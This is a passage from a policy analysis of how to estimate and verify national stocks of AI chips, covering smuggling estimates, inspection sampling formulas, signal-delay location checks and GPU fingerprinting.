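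The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists had found about a quarter of diverted computing power, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent. Going from one end of that range to the other changes the total eightfold. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI relied partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Combining the two methods narrowed the range, which would be fully justified only if their errors were independent, but some of the same deals appear in the evidence for both.

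Other estimates have similarly wide ranges:

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates from CNAS (a Washington think tank), ChinaTalk (a newsletter) and Epoch AI agree, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its seller calculation on CNAS's method, so if CNAS misjudged the number or size of sellers, the mistake could affect all three estimates. CNAS (2025) also had limited evidence. It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data was patchy and probably unreliable.

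Differences in definition can matter as much as missing data. CSIS cites an estimate that more than 1 million downgraded Nvidia chips reached China through gray markets, over twice Epoch AI's count of all smuggled chips. Analysts think Nvidia shipped about 1 million of its downgraded H20s in 2024, when selling them to China was legal, so the estimate CSIS cites may include legal sales.

Searching for individual shipments gives a much lower figure. C4ADS (2026), a report by a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The customs gap between China and Malaysia described earlier is $3.2 billion by the figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 240 times as much, though it may not all be smuggling. C4ADS says its findings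 almost certainly understate the true volume. CSET concludes that diversion to China is indisputable but that its exact volume is unknown.

Recent prosecutions add detail but don't establish the total. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes four American cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026, with 11 people charged and two guilty pleas. At $31,000 each, $974 million would buy about 31,000 chips. A front company allegedly bought the hardware, and the paperwork named a buyer who never took delivery. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over more than $300 million worth of servers. This may be one of the same four cases.

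Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure and also charged Supermicro employees, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). If each server held eight chips, the shipment totaled about 2,600 H100-equivalents, which is well above the strict significant quantity but would be 0.02 percent of the example country's stock. Double reporting might not have exposed the scheme, because it allegedly involved insiders at both the chip designer and the server maker.

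### Plausible accuracy of each method

The ranges below are judgments, because no country has tried any of these methods on a whole fleet of chips. They assume mostly honest companies and a system that has been running for several years.

The estimate for accounts of single chips starts from the alert rate in European pharmacies. Receipts, repairs and retirements in the example country would make 6 million entries a year. If 0.08 percent of them were wrong, all in the same direction, the accounts would be off by 4,800 chips, or 0.04 percent. Unreported retirements could easily double or triple that error. Consignment accounts would probably be several times less accurate, since they miss swaps and small repairs, and a single mistake can involve 1,440 chips. The range for clusters comes mainly from the registration rates discussed earlier, which would leave between 100,000 and 650,000 chips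 off the first list. The range for outside estimates allows for some errors cancelling out across chip models.

The last column shows the smallest loss that each method would usually reveal, using the same detection and false-alarm targets as before. Single-chip accounts should be accurate enough for a loose agreement, and consignment accounts might be if companies kept them well. The national balance alone would not reliably reveal the loss of 1,000 chips under any method. Even if every chip had a serial number, missing chips would be hard to distinguish from thousands of unresolved clerical errors.

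| Method | Plausible error (judgment) | Error in a stock of 13 million | Loss it would usually reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chips, by serial number | 0.02% to 0.1% | 2,600 to 13,000 | 9,000 to 47,000 |
| Consignments | 0.1% to 0.5% | 13,000 to 65,000 | 47,000 to 230,000 |
| Clusters | 1% to 5% | 130,000 to 650,000 | 470,000 to 2.3 million |
| Outside estimates | 10% to 25% | 1.3 million to 3.3 million | 4.7 million to 12 million |

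## Checking the reports against real chips

Accounts can balance on paper and still list chips that are broken, fake or gone, as in the alleged Supermicro scheme, so inspectors have to compare some entries with actual chips.

### How many chips to check

Nuclear inspectors use a standard approximation to decide how many items to check:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the declared stock, d is the number of false entries the inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the risk they accept of missing all d. An entry is false if the chip is absent, does not work or is a weaker model than the owner declared. If inspectors choose n chips at random, they miss any given false entry with probability 1 − n/N and miss all d with probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β gives the formula.

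For the example country's 10 million chips, the number of checks would be:

| False entries | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 230 | 300 | 460 |
| 10,000 | 2,300 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry, inspectors need about 3N ÷ d checks, where N is the number of chips reported and d is the number of false entries. If 1 percent of entries are false, they need about 300 checks whether the country has 10 million chips or 100 million. But a significant quantity is a fixed number of chips, so the number of checks needed to detect it grows with the fleet. Once the example country has 13 million chips, finding at least one of 1,000 false entries takes about 39,000 checks.

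The formula assumes that inspectors follow up every mismatch until they can explain it. If clerks had made mistakes in 0.08 percent of entries, which is the alert rate in European pharmacies, a sample of 30,000 chips would contain about 24 innocent errors. A thousand deliberately false entries would add only about three more mismatches. An inspector who dismissed mismatches as typing errors would probably dismiss those three too.

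A check also has to be able to recognize a false chip. Besides reading the sticker, an inspector should read the identity stored in the chip and run a short speed test, because a dishonest owner can move stickers onto dummies. If the check recognized only 80 percent of false chips, inspectors would need 375 checks instead of 300.

### Sampling site by site

The example country keeps 9 million chips at 90 large sites and the other million in 2,000 small clusters. Inspectors would have to visit about 115 places to check a random sample of 300 chips from the whole list, and about 1,640 to check a sample of 30,000. Travel would probably cost more than the checks.

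Inspectors would do better to visit every large site and check the same share of chips at each than to check 3,000 chips at each of ten large sites. Visiting only ten would save on travel, but if an owner had put all the false entries at one large site, the inspectors would have only a one-in-nine chance of going there. If they instead visit every large site and check 300 of every 100,000 chips, they have about a 5 percent chance of missing all 1,000 false entries (0.997^1000), whether a thief took all the chips from one site or about 11 from each of the 90.

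The 300 chips should be in 300 different servers. Someone who replaces chips with dummies is likely to replace whole servers, so a thousand false chips might fill 125 of a site's 12,500 eight-chip servers. Inspectors who opened 38 servers and checked every chip inside would have about a 32 percent chance of finding a dummy. If they checked one chip in each of 300 servers, they would check about as many chips but have a 95 percent chance.

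Small clusters are harder to check. If 200 of the 2,000 existed only on paper, 30 random visits would probably include at least one of them. If only two were invented, with 1,000 reported chips between them, the inspectors would need about 1,550 visits for a similar chance of finding one.

### Why the choice must come late

All these figures assume that the owner can't predict which chips the inspectors will choose. Rehman's objection to "periodic" audits applies here too. A thousand accelerators fit in 14 racks, so an owner with a week's warning could borrow the missing chips from another site.

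The owner should therefore submit the list of chips first, so that nobody can alter it to suit the sample. The inspectors then arrive, stop outgoing deliveries and draw rack and slot numbers at random, preferably by a method the owner can watch. The owner has a few hours to give them access, and two hours would be about right for chips. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a state normally gets at least 24 hours' notice of a visit, or as little as two hours if inspectors are already at the site.

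Inspectors should also record every serial number they read. Otherwise, an owner with several sites could move one set of genuine chips ahead of the inspection team and present it repeatedly.

Even surprise visits are likely to miss short absences. Inspectors who visit a site once a year on a random day have about a 2 percent chance of arriving during a particular eight-day period, which is long enough for 1,440 H100s to finish a banned run of 10^24 operations. More frequent checks would have to be remote.

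### Locating a chip by signal delay

In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* set out the main proposal for remote checks. It considers three ways to locate a chip. GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 meters, but satellite signals may not reach a chip inside a data center, and anyone can fake them with equipment costing about $200. Nearby phone masts and wireless routers can place a device within 50 to 500 meters in a city, but they rely on insecure systems, and the chip would typically need an antenna. Measuring signal delay can only place a chip within 10 to 1,000 kilometers, but the result is much harder to fake.

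Suppose an owner has declared a chip at a data center near Kuala Lumpur. A delay check works like this:

1. A trusted server at a known address in Kuala Lumpur, which IAPS calls a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer.
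3. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, say 3 milliseconds.
4. Light travels 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum, so in 3 milliseconds it could go at most 450 kilometers out and 450 back. The chip must be within that distance.
5. Landmarks in other cities repeat the check, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

China is well over 1,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 10 milliseconds. This check therefore rules out China but not Singapore. If the signal travels through optical fiber, where light moves at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, the 450-kilometer limit would fall to 300 kilometers.

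An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer than it is, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. A busy network can also slow a reply, so a slow reply is a reason to investigate, not proof that the chip has moved. Landmarks have to be fairly close to the declared sites, or even replies that the owner has not delayed will leave a large area in which the chip could be.

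Some versions of the method estimate distance from normal internet speeds, which gives a smaller circle. IAPS warns that an owner could defeat this with "dark fiber", a private cable without the usual detours and congestion, because the faster reply would make a distant chip look close. Inspectors who use only the speed of light avoid this problem, but their circles are larger.

IAPS recommended combining the checks with a central chip registry, so that an authority could compare each result with the declared location. It also pointed out that a missing reply can be informative, for example when the chip used to respond. Using missing replies this way would need careful limits on a fleet of 10 million chips, because if 1 percent failed to answer on an ordinary day, that would be 100,000 chips, as many as the loose significant quantity. An authority would do better to look for sudden changes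 at one site.

### CSET's assessment

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* is a more cautious study of the same idea. It compares inspections (physical, mail-in and video), inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. It judges each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and delay checks met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also weak on accuracy or verifiability.

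The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. This is a strong result, but it depends on the simulation's assumptions about how smugglers would respond. CSET recommends a central system of delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

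On cost, CSET describes the system as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS was more optimistic in 2024 and expected a software-only scheme to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The cost depends partly on the number of landmarks. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. Renting 500 servers at an assumed $200 a month each would cost $1.2 million a year, so IAPS's budget would suit a smaller network around a few countries.

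Staff may cost more than servers. If 0.1 percent of the example country's chips gave a suspicious result each year, officials would have 10,000 cases to review. At two hours per case, they would need about 12 full-time staff, not counting inspectors sent to check chips on site.

CSET thinks delay checks would help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. It also warns that the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention. The best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell two data centers in the same city apart. The checks also can't show who is renting a chip, and a well-resourced adversary might make a chip appear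 to be somewhere permitted.

A chip agreement would therefore need another way to detect short moves. A specialist described one possibility in Semiconductor Engineering, in which neighboring machines regularly confirm that they are still together. This doesn't reveal their location, but an owner who wanted to move one rack unnoticed would have to move the neighboring racks too. If the landmarks showed that some machines were near the declared site, these confirmations could show that the rest were with them.

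### Copied keys and hardware fingerprints

A delay check is only as secure as the key inside the chip. If someone extracts the key, they can put it in a decoy at the declared site and ship the real chip elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its key storage to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Such attackers could use laboratory tools such as focused ion beams or laser microscopes.

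One proposal is to identify a chip by tiny manufacturing differences. Many parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs slightly between GPUs. Before a sale, the manufacturer would run the race with many different starting numbers and record the results. An inspector's server could later send one of those numbers, compare the new result with the record and time the reply. Each number would be used once, so a decoy could not replay an earlier answer.

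Tee and Happel tested this on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud service. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two starting numbers, or 480 runs in total. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time. With so few chips, the true accuracy of the paired test could still be as low as 98.5 percent. At that accuracy, one round of checks on 10 million chips would produce 150,000 wrong results. Similar fingerprints might also be more common in a larger fleet.

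Timing could be an even bigger problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, while a signal travels through 100 kilometers of fiber and back in one millisecond. A 1 percent variation in running time, or 29 milliseconds, could therefore hide a move of 2,900 kilometers. An owner might also speed up the calculation to gain time. Tee and Happel acknowledge this risk. They have yet to show that fingerprints stay the same as chips age, travel or change temperature, or that nobody can simulate the fingerprints. For now, the method is a promising addition to stored keys rather than a replacement.

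### Objections to remote checks

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Tech Policy Press similarly argues that real-time tracking cannot work at scale because chips are inside servers, often in opaque facilities with several layers of ownership.

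The technical part of this objection has weakened. A former Intel firmware engineer quoted by AI Frontiers thinks Nvidia would need only a modest firmware update, since the chips already have the necessary communication hardware. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US audits. It is free and open source (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026) and uses signal delays and data from the servers (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

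Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, enough for a useful trial but only about half a percent of the 20 million accelerators that the largest designers had shipped by the end of 2025. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will start. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports the tool relies on work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older chips may be able to join later, since Transformer reports that developers have already demonstrated a delay check on H100s. Until they do, most of an existing fleet would depend on physical inspection.

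Some sites have no outside connection, often for security reasons, so a landmark cannot reach their chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that such sites could have on-site audits instead. That is reasonable for a few military or research centers, but if owners could disconnect whenever they liked, offline sites would be the obvious place to keep dummies. An agreement should require owners to declare which sites are disconnected and should provide for more frequent inspections there.

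The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (Dalton, 2026) calls the tracking mandate a new "attack surface", meaning another possible way in for hackers. It also objects that attaching the bill to the annual defense bill has limited debate. Supporters reply that the bill rules out the most alarming features. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside an approved area.

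That reply deals with deliberate controls but not accidental flaws, which any software that answers messages from the internet can have. The fear of remote shutdown also has some basis, because IAPS's 2024 proposal listed disabling chips as one option if nobody could verify their location. Governments could reduce both risks by publishing the code, keeping it separate from customers' work and limiting it to signing a number and replying.

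Foreign customers might refuse tracked chips, or they might accept tracking in exchange for easier access. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US license rules were a time-consuming hurdle for honest customers. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped win approval. A chip agreement could similarly offer fewer visits to sites whose chips reply reliably.

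### Chips that nobody declared

Random inspections and delay checks only test chips that someone has declared. Inspectors cannot sample a warehouse that its owner never registered, and landmark servers cannot measure delays to its chips if they are not connected. Satellite images and electricity records can help to find large sites, as described earlier. Production records provide another check, because they list chips without relying on the owner.

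Suppose packaging plants and foreign exporters report 4.05 million chips bound for the example country in a year, but the country's register shows only 4 million arrivals. If both lists include serial numbers, a computer can identify the 50,000 unregistered chips and the last company that reported having each one. Inspectors can start with those companies.

If companies have sealed their lists, inspectors can sample from the production side. They choose serial numbers from the factories' lists and ask the national authority to show where each chip is now. By the sampling formula, about 240 serial numbers would give a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 50,000 unregistered chips. If only 1,000 chips were unregistered, inspectors would need about 12,000 serial numbers. Checking that many a year is realistic because most checks would require opening a list, not visiting a building.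 The inspectors should still visit some of the chips, because an authority could invent an address.

Sampling from the owners' lists reveals entries with no matching chip, and sampling from the factories' lists reveals chips that the owners left out, so an agreement needs both. Factory records still miss any chips that a plant never reported, such as good chips that a packager recorded as failures. Wafer counts provide a rough check on this, but an error of one percentage point in the estimated yield would change the expected output by about 1% of the chips on the wafers, or at least 40,000 chips for 4 million packages. That is less than the loose significant quantity but 40 times the strict one. The records also start only when the reporting duty does, so for older chips the authorities would have to rely on records of past sales.

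### A year of inspections in the example country

A national authority or treaty body could combine these methods in one annual plan. The landmarks would contact every chip that can reply at least once a day, and inspectors would trace 12,000 serial numbers from the factories' lists. The site visits would be:

| Task | Visits | Chips checked |
|---|---|---|
| Every large site once, 300 chips each | 90 | 27,000 |
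| Repeat visits to 30 large sites chosen at random | 30 | 9,000 |
| Small clusters chosen at random, 30 chips each | 200 | 6,000 |
| Follow-up of suspicious results and mismatched reports | 50 | As needed |
| Total | 370 | 42,000 plus follow-ups |

Without repeat visits, an owner whose site was inspected in January could safely remove chips until December. The total number of inspections is about ten times what the United States and Russia carried out together in 2011. If a team of four needs three days for a large site or a follow-up, and a team of two needs one day for a small cluster, the plan takes about 2,400 inspector-days. If each inspector spends 100 days a year at sites, 25 inspectors could do the work.

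The table shows how likely the site visits alone would be to catch different kinds of diversion, assuming that inspectors recognize every false chip they check and leave aside any follow-ups:

| Diversion | Chance of detection in a year |
|---|---|
| 100,000 false entries at large sites, all year | Over 99% |
| 1,000 dummies at large sites, all year | At least 95% |
| 14,500 chips in 29 small clusters that exist only on paper | 95% |
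| 1,000 chips in two small clusters that exist only on paper | 19% |
| 1,440 chips taken from one large site for eight days | 3% |
| 100,000 chips that nobody declared | None |

Daily delay checks would improve the odds of catching the 1,440 chips, because the chips would either stop replying or reply from the wrong place. An owner could still move them to a building a few miles away, where only the neighboring machines would reveal the change. If a plant had reported making the 100,000 undeclared chips, the serial numbers on its list would probably expose them.

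Under a loose agreement, the plan would therefore probably catch a significant quantity unless the chips came from unreported production or predated the records. Under a strict one, it would probably catch 1,000 chips missing all year from large sites, but it would usually miss the same number hidden behind false entries for small clusters. Raising the chance of catching these to 95 percent would take about 1,550 cluster visits a year instead of 200. Moving all the chips in small clusters into ten monitored buildings of 100,000 each, much as MIRI's draft proposes, would reduce the 1,550 visits to ten.
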